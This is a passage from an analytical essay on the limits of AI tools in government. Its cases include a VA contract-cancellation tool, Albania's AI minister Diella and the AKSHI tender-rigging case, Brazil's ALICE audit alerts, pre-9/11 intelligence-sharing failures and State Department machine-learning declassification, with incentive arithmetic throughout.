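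The tool made basic errors. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages, though the contracts were often much longer. By ProPublica's count, it also listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. Lavingia told the reporters that mistakes were made and that nobody should run the code and simply act on its output. The VA said that its staff reviewed the contracts before any decision.

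Better technology would remove many of these errors. Current models can read an entire contract, and a program can take the price from the VA's own records instead of relying on a model's guess. But the instructions to the model also set a policy, treating contracts for direct patient care as essential and many others as expendable, including work that VA staff could supposedly do themselves. The model had no information on whether a given hospital had the staff to take over that work. Staffing data could fix that, but someone would still have to decide what counts as essential. A hospital director, a researcher and a budget cutter could read the same accurate summary of the gene-sequencing contract and disagree about whether to keep it.

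The number of cancelled contracts can't measure how much the tool achieved either. The administration had already ordered agencies to review their contracts and cut spending, so VA officials would have cancelled some contracts without the tool. Measuring its contribution would require comparing its list with one that experienced contract staff drew up in the same time, then following both sets of contracts to see which cancellations saved money and which the VA had to reverse.

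## Public procurement: Albania's AI minister and other anti-corruption systems

Errors in the Pentagon's accounts are mostly accidents, but in public procurement, where governments buy goods, works and services, the person who writes the records may want them to mislead. Governments usually award large contracts by tender. They publish what they need and the conditions a supplier must meet, firms submit bids, and a committee picks the cheapest or best bid that qualifies. Several governments have tried using AI to guard against cheating, and Albania made an AI system a minister.

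### How officials and firms rig a tender

Suppose a town needs 200 laptops, and the official in charge has promised the contract to a friend's firm. The official can require a weight and a set of ports that only the friend's model has, or a certificate that few firms hold, and can set a generous price ceiling. If a rival bids anyway, the committee can reject the bid over a missing signature. The friend may also get two other firms to submit higher bids so that the contest looks real, and let them win the next contracts in return. Once the contract is signed, the official can approve a price increase or accept worse laptops than it describes.

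Most of these steps leave traces in the documents, but some of the most important facts never reach paper.

| Step | What a model reading the documents can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored specification | Conditions that few firms or only one product can meet | Whether the buyer really needs them |
| Inflated price ceiling | A ceiling far above market prices | Who agreed to inflate the estimate |
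| Exclusion of rivals | Cheaper bids that the committee keeps rejecting on minor grounds | Threats, and firms that gave up bidding |
| Collusive bids | Shared owners, copied text, firms that take turns winning | Agreements made in person |
| Later contract changes | Price rises soon after signing, if it has the amendments | Whether the goods match the contract |

None of these signs proves corruption, since a hospital may need a scanner that only one firm makes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a model flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about seven in ten warnings are false. If its flags blocked awards automatically, they would block 95 honest ones. If auditors use the flags only to choose which files to read, they read 135 files instead of 1,000 and still see 40 of the 50 rigged tenders.

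### Diella's promise and its actual work

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI assistant, would join the cabinet and be responsible for public procurement. It would assess every bid independently and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella started that January as a chatbot and now works within e-Albania, the government's website for public services. On screen it appears as a woman in traditional dress. The actress Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission, which the government denies.

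So far Diella has done much less than Rama promised. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a New York Times article from January 2026, that it helps people apply for government services online, replacing a system of bribes for documents and appointments. A tool can stop such bribes largely by itself because it removes the clerk who took the money, much as a payment reform in India cut officials out of the flow of funds. Diella was not yet working on tenders, but would "soon" summarise applications and assess which bidder was best qualified.

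AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the government had not published details of Diella's software. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* found that the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, though it had promised that auditors could check Diella's decisions.

Jakes cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who wrote in December 2025 that the AI minister had improved the "efficiency and impartiality" of procurement decisions, though they still called Albania's overall record problematic, particularly for construction and tourism contracts. The basis for this praise is unclear, since the tender function had still not started a month later. Andi Hoxhaj, a law scholar at King's College London, made the more modest case that Diella was Rama's way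 of showing the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, that he takes its worries about corruption seriously.

Jakes adds that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented, because it is meant to prevent corruption rather than detect it. But Albania could estimate this the same way the Pentagon could test its audit software, by starting the tender function in half of its ministries and comparing the number of bidders and the winning prices with those in the other half.

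### The case against the agency that built it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it. The agency reports to the prime minister's office and buys much of the state's computer equipment and software. In December 2025, the Special Prosecution Office against Corruption and Organised Crime (SPAK) accused eight people of rigging the agency's tenders, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. The accused included its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director, Hava Delibashi. SPAK alleges that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, created the criminal group behind the scheme.

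Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025), a reprint from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, uses court documents to describe the alleged method. It began with the price ceiling, which AKSHI set by averaging companies' cost estimates. The same companies then bid for the work, so they had an incentive to estimate high. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), a commentary very critical of Rama, quotes Agasi from the prosecutors' file: "The project is 2 million, we'll make it 4."

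Prosecutors say that AKSHI then kept rivals out by declaring tenders secret or by demanding security clearances that the work did not require. A tender for the Civil Aviation Authority required a clearance although the authority's data were not classified. When other firms offered lower prices, AKSHI often disqualified them. One businessman kept appealing. In August 2025, men posing as investigators kidnapped him, showed him a list of tenders and threatened to kill him and his family unless he withdrew his complaints. He withdrew them.

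Software could have detected some of this. Agasi's company reported a profit of about 96 per cent of its revenue in its first few months, and prosecutors suspect that it existed only to receive money for services it never provided. A program that linked company accounts to contracts could have flagged the company within a year. It could also have detected that one bidder dropped several appeals at once, but not why.

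IntelliNews points out that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is no evidence that anyone tampered with the system. It does show the limits of the job Rama gave it. If Diella had scored AKSHI's bids in 2024, even perfect impartiality would not have prevented the alleged rigging, which took place when officials wrote the conditions. Diella would have rejected firms without the required clearance, as the committee did. A system that flagged suspicious conditions would have been more useful, but its warnings would have gone to an agency whose two most senior officials are now accused.

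The case has not reached trial. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners but had indicted nobody, according to IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. Police caught Agasi on 26 August after eight months on the run (Gazeta Jon, *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit*, 2026). His lawyer says he took no part in the tenders (*Arrestimi i Ergys Agasit, flet avokati Maks Haxhia*, 2026).

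Karçanaj, who no longer runs the agency, spent months under house arrest until the High Court eased the restrictions on her. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) reported on 17 November that she was still under investigation, had to check in with the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country.

### Brazil's tender alerts and municipal audits

Other systems look for suspicious cases and leave the decision to people. The best-known is ALICE (a Portuguese acronym for "analysis of tenders and notices"). Brazil's federal comptroller, which audits government spending, developed it in the mid-2010s, and the Federal Court of Accounts also uses it. ALICE searches newly published tenders every day for warning signs, such as conditions that restrict competition, and emails the results to auditors.

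ALICE's main strength is that it alerts auditors before a contract is signed, when they can still ask the agency to correct the notice and the court can suspend the tender. Neither step requires proof that the official meant to cheat, which would take years, so the tool is useful even where prosecutions are rare. It does little about bribes, threats or poor goods delivered later.

ALICE has stayed in use under Presidents Temer, Bolsonaro and Lula. Its first version mostly searched for patterns in the text. Current language models could compare a whole specification with the products on the market and explain which conditions rule out which suppliers, so better technology would probably still help a good deal.

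A second Brazilian example is about choosing which towns to audit. From 2003 the comptroller picked towns by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (2025), asked whether a model could choose better. They matched the audit results with detailed municipal budgets from 2001 to 2012 and trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict from a town's budget alone whether auditors would find corruption. They tested it on towns left out of the training data.

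In the researchers' simulations, auditing the towns with the highest predicted risk would have uncovered almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery, for the same number of audits. Without a lottery, the governing party might aim audits at its rivals, so the researchers also simulated a rule that audited each party's towns at the same rate. The gains were similar.

This result was possible because the towns had been chosen by lottery, so the audits gave the model a representative sample of the whole country, as the test holes in Flint did for lead pipes. If the comptroller sent every auditor where the model pointed, the model would get no new data on the other towns, and mayors might work out which budget entries to disguise. Keeping some random audits would limit both problems. The study is a simulation on old data, so it estimates how many corrupt towns auditors would have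 found, but not how mayors would have responded.

Suppose a mayor can make 100,000 reais by rigging a contract, the chance of an audit is 5 per cent, and the penalty after an audit that finds corruption is worth 1.5 million. The expected penalty is 5 per cent of 1.5 million, or 75,000, so rigging pays. If better targeting of audits raises the chance to 9.5 per cent for corrupt towns, the expected penalty becomes 142,500 and rigging no longer pays. But if courts act on only one in three of the audits that find corruption, the expected penalty falls to 47,500 and rigging pays again, despite the better targeting.

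There is evidence that Brazilian mayors respond to this threat. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, uses the same lottery to compare towns that had been audited before with towns that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and raised the likelihood of legal action by 20 per cent. In their model, most of the reduction comes from mayors expecting more serious consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution. The reduction is modest, but the towns were chosen at random rather than for signs of corruption.

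### The system that Chinese counties switched off

China's "Zero Trust" system seems to have been good at finding misconduct, though almost everything publicly known about it comes from a South China Morning Post report of February 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed the system and tested it from 2012 in 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. It could search more than 150 government databases and link, for example, an official's family to an unusual property purchase or a public contract.

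According to the newspaper, the system had caught 8,721 officials in misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. So the chance of being caught (p) rose a great deal, but the punishment (F) stayed small for most of those caught.

Several places, including Mayang county in Hunan province, had since switched the system off. A researcher involved in the project suggested that officials there might not have been comfortable with it. If so, the people the system monitored, or their superiors, controlled p as well as F. But a county with nothing to hide could also have dropped the system because it explained its conclusions poorly, so disciplinary staff had to verify each case themselves, or because it was doubtful whether the law allowed a machine to search such sensitive records. Because the report dates from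 2019, it does not show whether any locality still runs the system in 2026.

Rama can likewise change or withdraw Diella, since AKSHI answers to his office. Brazil's tools are better protected because the bodies that use them do not run the tenders being examined, and the Federal Court of Accounts does not answer to the president.

### Prosecution without the AI minister

Albania has such an independent body, SPAK, which began work in 2019. According to The Albanian Mechanism, investigators pieced the AKSHI case together from seemingly unrelated files, including a smuggling inquiry, a drug case from Italy and the report of a kidnapping, rather than starting with tender software.

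SPAK has also pursued people far more powerful than the heads of an IT agency. In 2025 it charged Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister and a close ally of Rama, with manipulating the tender for a €190 million road tunnel. The democracy monitor International IDEA (2025) described her as the highest-ranking sitting official under investigation in Albania. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) reported that the case had grown to cover about €400 million in public contracts. She has denied wrongdoing. On 5 December 2026, Tirana Times' *Former Defense Minister Xhaçka Under Corruption Investigation* (2026) reported that Xhaçka could not leave Albania and that police had arrested her husband, a former Socialist lawmaker.

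Charges may not lead to penalties, and several people can still reduce F before a case ends. Balluku had immunity as a member of parliament, and Rama would not tell Jakes whether he supported lifting it. In September 2026, a court put the head of the state intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, under house arrest on suspicion of helping Agasi while he was a fugitive. Hyseni denies this, and Rama called the arrest an "extreme measure", according to Delia-Kaci, in *Rama*. Rama has also complained that SPAK's work adds to Albania's very high number of pretrial detainees, but Jakes found that only about 14 of the roughly 2,800 people detained before trial in 2024 were held in corruption cases.

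The government may tolerate SPAK partly because Albania's chances of joining the European Union depend on progress against corruption. An EU report in November 2025 praised the office's results against high-level corruption but found that corruption remained widespread in sensitive sectors. This outside pressure probably protects F more than any feature of a procurement system could.

Independent prosecutors were not enough to prevent the alleged AKSHI scheme, which ran from about 2023 to 2025, years after SPAK opened. The people involved may have thought that nobody would notice, or that their friends would protect them. If they thought nobody would notice, better detection would help, and it is more useful now that prosecutors have shown they will act on what they find.

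A more promising tool for Albania would therefore look more like ALICE than like a minister. It would check the conditions and price ceilings before firms bid, and send its warnings to SPAK and the state's auditors as well as to the agency running the tender. It would also need access to the tenders that officials declare secret, because officials could otherwise avoid its checks by classifying a contract. Parliament or the government would have to grant that access, and some of their members might prefer to keep those files closed.

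## Intelligence sharing and secrecy

Prosecutors say Albanian officials declared tenders secret to keep rival bidders out. Intelligence agencies have better reasons for secrecy, since a leaked report can get an informant killed or ruin a satellite system that cost billions of dollars. But they also withhold information from colleagues who need it, for reasons that are harder to defend.

One obstacle to sharing intelligence is competition for credit. The Belfer Center's *Creating Intelligence as a Community*, a paper on the 18 US intelligence organisations, points out that agencies compete to be first with an important story. Each agency also has its own chain of command and funding, so it has a position to protect when somebody proposes a joint system.

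Officials also withhold information to avoid blame. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, explains that officials who share a secret improperly risk prosecution or discipline and gain little by sharing properly, while "there are no punishments for not sharing information". In the terms used earlier, F is high for a leak and zero for a failure to share, which adds to the temptation to withhold that the two agencies with fraud files already faced.

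### What the agencies knew before the attacks

US agencies had several chances to find two of the future 9/11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The first came in January 2000, when the two men attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had come across the names "Khalid" and "Nawaf" and suspected a plot. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA's database held enough to work out Nawaf's surname, and the State Department would then have found that he had a US visa. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests, and nobody asked it to identify him. Software that searched both agencies' records without waiting for a request might well have made the link.

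The CIA soon learned that Mihdhar had a visa too. In March 2000 it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It put neither man on a watchlist and did not tell the FBI. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. Several people in the unit tracking Osama bin Laden had opened the message about the flight, so a better search tool would only have found them the same message again.

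In January 2001 an informant shared by the FBI and the CIA recognised Khallad, an al-Qaeda official who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole*, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This tied Mihdhar to the bombing. The informant spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent did not know his languages. Meetings had to be short, so the CIA officer usually didn't translate for his FBI colleague, who was also a friend. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI could not see. Today's translation software could have let the FBI agent follow the conversation, so this was largely a technical problem.

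A different kind of exchange failed in New York on 11 June 2001, when an FBI analyst brought photographs from Kuala Lumpur to show the agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. She had earlier found the NSA's reports in a shared intelligence database, but nothing about the visas, because the CIA had never put its reports there. The NSA reports carried a warning not to pass them to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not share them. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but mentioned neither. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed he would volunteer anything relevant. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

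A cross-agency search would have helped her only if the CIA had opened its files to it. Software might have taken only minutes to approve passing on the NSA reports, if the Justice Department had let it decide. The CIA analyst needed no software to share what he knew, because he was in the room with the people who could use it.

That summer another FBI analyst went through the old files in her free time. She started on 24 July and by 21 August had found the messages about both men, a job that AI could now do in minutes. The 9/11 Commission found that a week later the FBI asked its New York office to search for Mihdhar but labelled the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

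The Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have prevented the attacks by itself, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. These cases are therefore better evidence of why information isn't shared than of what sharing it would have achieved.

The Commission also described a period when agencies shared information. In December 1999, Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. For a few weeks, warnings reached even local police and airport managers. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, took part. Senior officials and the public were paying attention, but the agencies had no new computers. The sharing stopped when the alert ended.

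### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that the technology for sharing intelligence already existed but there were no rules for using it. But the FBI lacked the technology even for its own files. Its agents relied on paper and an obsolete database that made it hard to search other offices' investigations.

In June 2001 the FBI hired a contractor to put a modern interface on its old software. After the September 11 attacks it asked for a new system, the Virtual Case File, which would let agents open, search and share cases electronically. The contractor delivered a first version in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), a staff report, describes how FBI testers found 400 problems but withheld the list from the contractor because they feared it would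 fix those and not look for others. The contractor wanted another $56.5 million to finish the first version. On 8 March 2005 the FBI cancelled the project, which had cost about $170 million.

The FBI's old case file system was a technical bottleneck. Even when an agent was willing to share a file, colleagues in other offices could not easily find it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) found that the system still significantly hampered the FBI's work more than three years after the September 11 attacks.

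The FBI failed to build a better case management system, the Virtual Case File, mostly because it lacked capacity. It had not defined what it needed, it rushed the schedule, and it went through four chief information officers in four years. One small part worked in a $17 million test, letting staff write case documents and send them for approval electronically. House investigators attributed this success to clear requirements, sensible milestones and close attention from senior managers. AI can now write much of the code for such a system, but someone at the FBI would still have to decide what the system should do. Even a fully working Virtual Case File would not have contained the CIA's messages about Mihdhar.

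### AI as a bridge between agencies

Officials call an agency's closed system a "stovepipe" because information rises to the top of the agency but isn't shared with other agencies. In 2025 Lieutenant Colonel Mark Bailey wrote that "AI offers a technical solution to the problem of stovepipes". He added that culture and trust matter just as much, and that shared systems would work only if agencies were willing to use them. *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, quotes him alongside several former officials.

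The first half of his claim is plausible. AI can translate documents, match different spellings of a name, and convert records from one agency's format to another's. It can also search without waiting for a request, which the NSA failed to do in January 2000.

Agencies can let others search their records without handing over the files. The Belfer Center's paper proposes a "data mesh", in which every agency keeps its own records and publishes a catalogue of them. Analysts at other agencies see only what their credentials allow, down to a single value in a table. Agencies can see who uses their data, so they could get credit when a record helps another agency solve a case, and the paper also suggests awards for sharing. This addresses the fear of losing control and some of the competition for credit. But an agency that wants to withhold a file can still set its access rules to exclude everyone.

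A third proposal is to have software judge whether an ally or another agency may see a report. For *Beyond NOFORN* (2022), the former intelligence officials Corbett and Danoy interviewed senior figures who thought that people could not keep checking each item by hand as the volume of data grows. They favoured starting with a small trial, perhaps on decades-old documents, and then moving to low-risk current subjects such as the Arctic or climate change.

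Intelligence agencies are adopting AI quickly. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security specialists, the NSA uses it to translate and sort intercepts in more than 90 languages, and the CIA uses a system called OSIRIS to summarise public sources. Some AI-generated products based on satellite imagery reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. But an analyst who finds a connection in seconds may still wait hours or days for another agency to approve its use. The piece attributes this delay to working methods rather than technology.

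Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, told AFCEA's magazine that the intelligence agencies are not yet ready, across the board, to pool their raw information. She said they want to protect their sources, and that FBI files contain information about Americans that the CIA usually has no legal right to see. Software that removed the names might solve the legal problem in some cases, but Congress or the courts would have to settle others. McAuliffe also warned that AI is making hackers better at breaking into systems, at least in the short term. That may add to the agencies' concern about their sources, because a pool of everyone's secrets is more valuable to a hacker than any one agency's share.

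David Cattler, formerly NATO's assistant secretary general for intelligence, thinks moving information is no longer the main difficulty. NATO's 32 members have 85 intelligence and security services and decide by consensus. If each service's AI draws a different conclusion from much the same data, the members still have to argue about which to believe.

### Reports that allies cannot see

The US government marks many of its secrets NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", which often keeps them from close allies too. Byman (2025) interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts for *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. He found that staff use NOFORN so often that it has become the default. One foreign official said his service gave information to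 the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later got it back labelled NOFORN.

Byman groups the obstacles to intelligence sharing under trust, autonomy, security, incompatible systems and bureaucracy. Sorting them by what a tool would change is more useful for deciding whether to buy one.

| Barrier | Type | What a perfect tool would change |
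|---|---|---|
| Networks that do not connect, and too few secure terminals | Technical | Nearly everything, once somebody approves the release |
| Too few trained staff to clear reports, and contradictory rules | Capacity | Much of the work, if an official accepts the tool's advice |
| Legal limits on sharing FBI information about citizens | Capacity | Some cases, by removing personal details |
| Punishment of junior staff for a wrong release | Incentive | Little, unless somebody else takes responsibility |
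| Several agencies that can each refuse | Incentive | Little, though it could speed up the answers |
| Allies' fear that the US will spy on them or slant what it shares | Incentive | Very little |

Technical barriers do limit intelligence sharing, and some are easy to remove. For example, an American secret network now has a menu option that marks a report as releasable to Japan. On other systems, governments cannot transfer reports even when both sides want to.

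Security concerns fall into more than one category. If Russian spies have penetrated an ally's service, as has happened repeatedly in Poland, an American officer who withholds a report may be making the right decision for the country. A tool can also help here, because better protection against intruders would make more sharing worthwhile.

The punishment of individuals for leaks is harder to fix with a tool. Suppose sending a report to an ally is worth 10 to the United States and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a leak that does 200 in harm. The expected harm is 2, so the country gains 8 on average by sending it. The analyst who decides gets nothing if the ally makes good use of the report, but loses 50 if it leaks and her superiors blame her. She expects to lose 0.5 by sharing it, so she marks it NOFORN.

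Software that cut the risk of a leak to 1 in 1,000 would reduce her expected loss to 0.05, but she would still gain nothing by sharing. A small reward for useful sharing would change her decision. So would a rule that made her write a long justification for every NOFORN label, if the effort were worse for her than a loss of 0.5.

Australia has something like the second rule. Corbett and Danoy report that its Defence Intelligence Organisation releases every finished report to the Five Eyes by default, and that staff need a strong justification and very senior approval to restrict a report further. The United States collects far more intelligence and has more to lose, so the same default might suit it less well. But the Australian rule shows that an agency doesn't need new technology to make staff justify restricting a report instead of sharing it.

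A foreign intelligence officer told Byman that senior American officials regularly order more sharing but little changes, because the people who manage the risk have different priorities. The agency that collected a piece of intelligence usually has to approve its release, so if a report draws on four agencies, any of them can block it. Some reforms after 2001 made this worse by putting more agencies in the same room, where the strictest one now often decides what a foreign colleague may see. Byman recommends releasing some documents automatically if nobody decides by a deadline, so that an agency couldn't block them by not answering.

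His evidence has limits. The interviews were anonymous and focused on problems, and most interviewees also stressed the value of existing cooperation. He admits that nobody can measure what more sharing would achieve.

Political decisions can also increase or reduce sharing. The United States passed far more intelligence to Ukraine and European allies after Russia's invasion in 2022. In March 2025, it briefly suspended its support to Ukraine, as the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* recounts. A faster connection between the two countries' systems would not have changed that decision.

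### The State Department's old cables

The US government must declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret. State Department reviewers used to read old cables, the messages between Washington and its embassies, one at a time. The vast majority were safe to release.

In late 2022 the US State Department began a machine learning pilot, training a model on declassification decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about confidential and secret cables from 1995 and 1996. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* reports that the department tested the model on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96 per cent of the time, and using it cut the number of cables that needed manual review by up to 63 per cent.

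The model scores each cable from 0 to 1. A low score means the cable resembles those that reviewers released, and a high score means it resembles those they kept secret. The department sets two cut-offs, such as 0.10 and 0.90, and people read every cable that scores between them.

The department first used the model on live work with the 1998 cables. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. At first the model confidently released 60 per cent of the cables, kept 1 per cent secret and reached no confident decision on the rest. Reviewers checked a sample of its decisions, and the department used the results to retrain it. The new version released 91 per cent, kept 1 per cent secret and reached no confident decision on 8 per cent. Reviewers then checked another sample.

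| Model's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed | Department expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, first check | 1,587 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Keep secret, first check | 1,427 | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| Release, second check | 2,037 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Keep secret, second check | 405 | 58.1% | 85.0% |

In the last row, reviewers wanted to release about 170 of the 405 cables that the model had marked as secret. The department investigated and found that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance. It explained the policy to them again, which resolved the problem. Without the model's decisions to compare against, the department might not have noticed the mistake.

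People decided whether to declassify 20 per cent of the 1998 cables, and the State Department accepted the model's decision on the other 80 per cent. The department kept about 2 per cent secret, and a person made each of those decisions. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

Because nearly every cable is harmless, a program that released everything would have matched 98 per cent of the final decisions on the 1998 cables. The number of secrets that get through matters more than the agreement rate. In the second check, reviewers objected to about 0.5 per cent of the cables that the model would have released. If that rate held for all the cables released on the model's decision, then of every 1,000 cables, about 4 were released that a reviewer would have withheld, while the department withheld 20. At the first check's rate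 of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have been wrongly released. Reviewers working alone also make mistakes, as the last row of the table shows, but the department has not published a comparable error rate for them.

### Backlogs and overclassification

Review backlogs look like a technical and capacity bottleneck, because with the model's help the department finished the 1998 cables in record time without any change in the rules or in staff incentives. The department also has too few people to handle public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In fiscal 2023 it received 15,713 requests and processed 12,576. It expects the review work to grow, since there are about 12 million classified emails from 2018 alone.

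Incentives helped because they already favoured finishing the work. Old records become public by law unless somebody objects in time, so a slow review could let real secrets out. The department's managers also accepted some risk of error. When somebody at a public meeting asked about mistaken releases, Eric Stein, the official in charge, asked whether the department should "just not release anything then". He called risk appetite a "real problem". An agency with more cautious managers could buy the same model and still have people read every page.

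The cables were also an easy case because they have a uniform structure, a model could learn from thousands of the department's past decisions, and most of the secrets in them had lost their value. A model that did well on them might do much worse on a new report from an informant.

For new documents, the incentives favor overclassification. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wrote that the rule for junior staff was "stamp, stamp, stamp". Nobody punishes an official for classifying too much, but an official who followed a tool's suggestion to classify at a lower level would take the blame if it was wrong. A tool trained on an agency's own past labels would also learn to overclassify. The State Department avoided this by training its tool on the decisions of later reviewers instead of the original labels.

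Confusion, as well as fear, may be part of the problem at the source. Corbett and Danoy found the release rules so numerous and ambiguous that a busy analyst picks NOFORN as the safe option. The State Department's reviewers also misread their guidance, although they released too much. Software can reduce that confusion. Experts have proposed an assistant that would work like a spell checker and help officials classify correctly, and a 2023 law required the government to research such tools.

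An agency could test whether analysts overclassify reports mainly out of confusion or out of fear of blame. It could give one group the AI assistant, a second a written promise of protection from blame, a third both, and a fourth neither. Experienced reviewers who did not know which group wrote each report would then judge how many were classified too highly. If the assistant reduced overclassification by itself, confusion was the main obstacle. If it did so only alongside the promise, the analysts had been afraid to follow it.

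Klein, a former chairman of the US government's privacy oversight board, warns that rival governments could train language models on stolen documents to guess the words behind the black boxes in released ones, using the length of each box as a clue. He suggests that agencies replace the boxes in new documents with short bracketed summaries, and use AI to try to recover the hidden text in their own releases before publishing them. If those attempts often succeed, some of the secrecy that looks excessive today will turn out to be justified, and agencies may have to release less even as reviewing becomes cheaper.

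## When a tool changes the incentives

The test for a political bottleneck is to imagine that a perfect tool arrives while everyone's incentives stay the same. Real tools often change those incentives, since they can make an agreement easier to reach, make a breach easier to notice, or leave fewer people worse off. Anyone who sorts problems into technical and political ones and builds tools only for the technical ones will miss these cases. Two of the best documented are the treaty that protects the ozone layer and a change in how India pays for public works.

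### Substitutes for CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Every country benefits from an intact ozone layer, even if it keeps using CFCs, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others.

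DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The next year two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making them. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1992 they agreed to end production in industrial countries by 1996. The world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

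Firms developed substitutes for CFCs because they expected regulation, and the substitutes then made stricter regulation cheaper. The Montreal Protocol also changed countries' incentives directly. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for bringing countries into the treaty.

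Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and the country gains 1 from its own cuts. It will stay out of an agreement to give them up whatever other countries do, which makes this a social dilemma. Now suppose trade restrictions cost a country that stays out 2 when few others have joined and 6 when most have. Joining is then better if most others have joined (1 + 6 > 5) but not if few have (1 + 2 < 5). The dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which a country joins if it expects the rest to join. If a better substitute then lowers the cost of giving up CFCs to 2.5, the country joins even when few others have (1 + 2 > 2.5). Without the trade restrictions it would still stay out, because 2.5 is more than 1.

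Detecting a violation still helps only if someone will act on it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations linked much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against the factories. The ozone case was also unusually favourable, because a few large firms made most of the CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements.

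### Paying for public works in India

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials have long stolen from the programme, partly by claiming wages for workers who do not exist. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a reform of the programme's payments in the state of Bihar.

Under the old system, a village council received an advance and asked for more when the money ran out. Officials at the block and district levels above it had to approve each request, and the workers' names reached the public database months later. Under the new system, a village official entered the workers' names and wages into a financial database, which released the money automatically. Auditors could check the names while people still remembered the work, and block and district officials could no longer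 hold up the money.

The state had already told districts to top up village accounts whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees, and the districts had ignored the instruction. But they had no authority to block a system that bypassed them.

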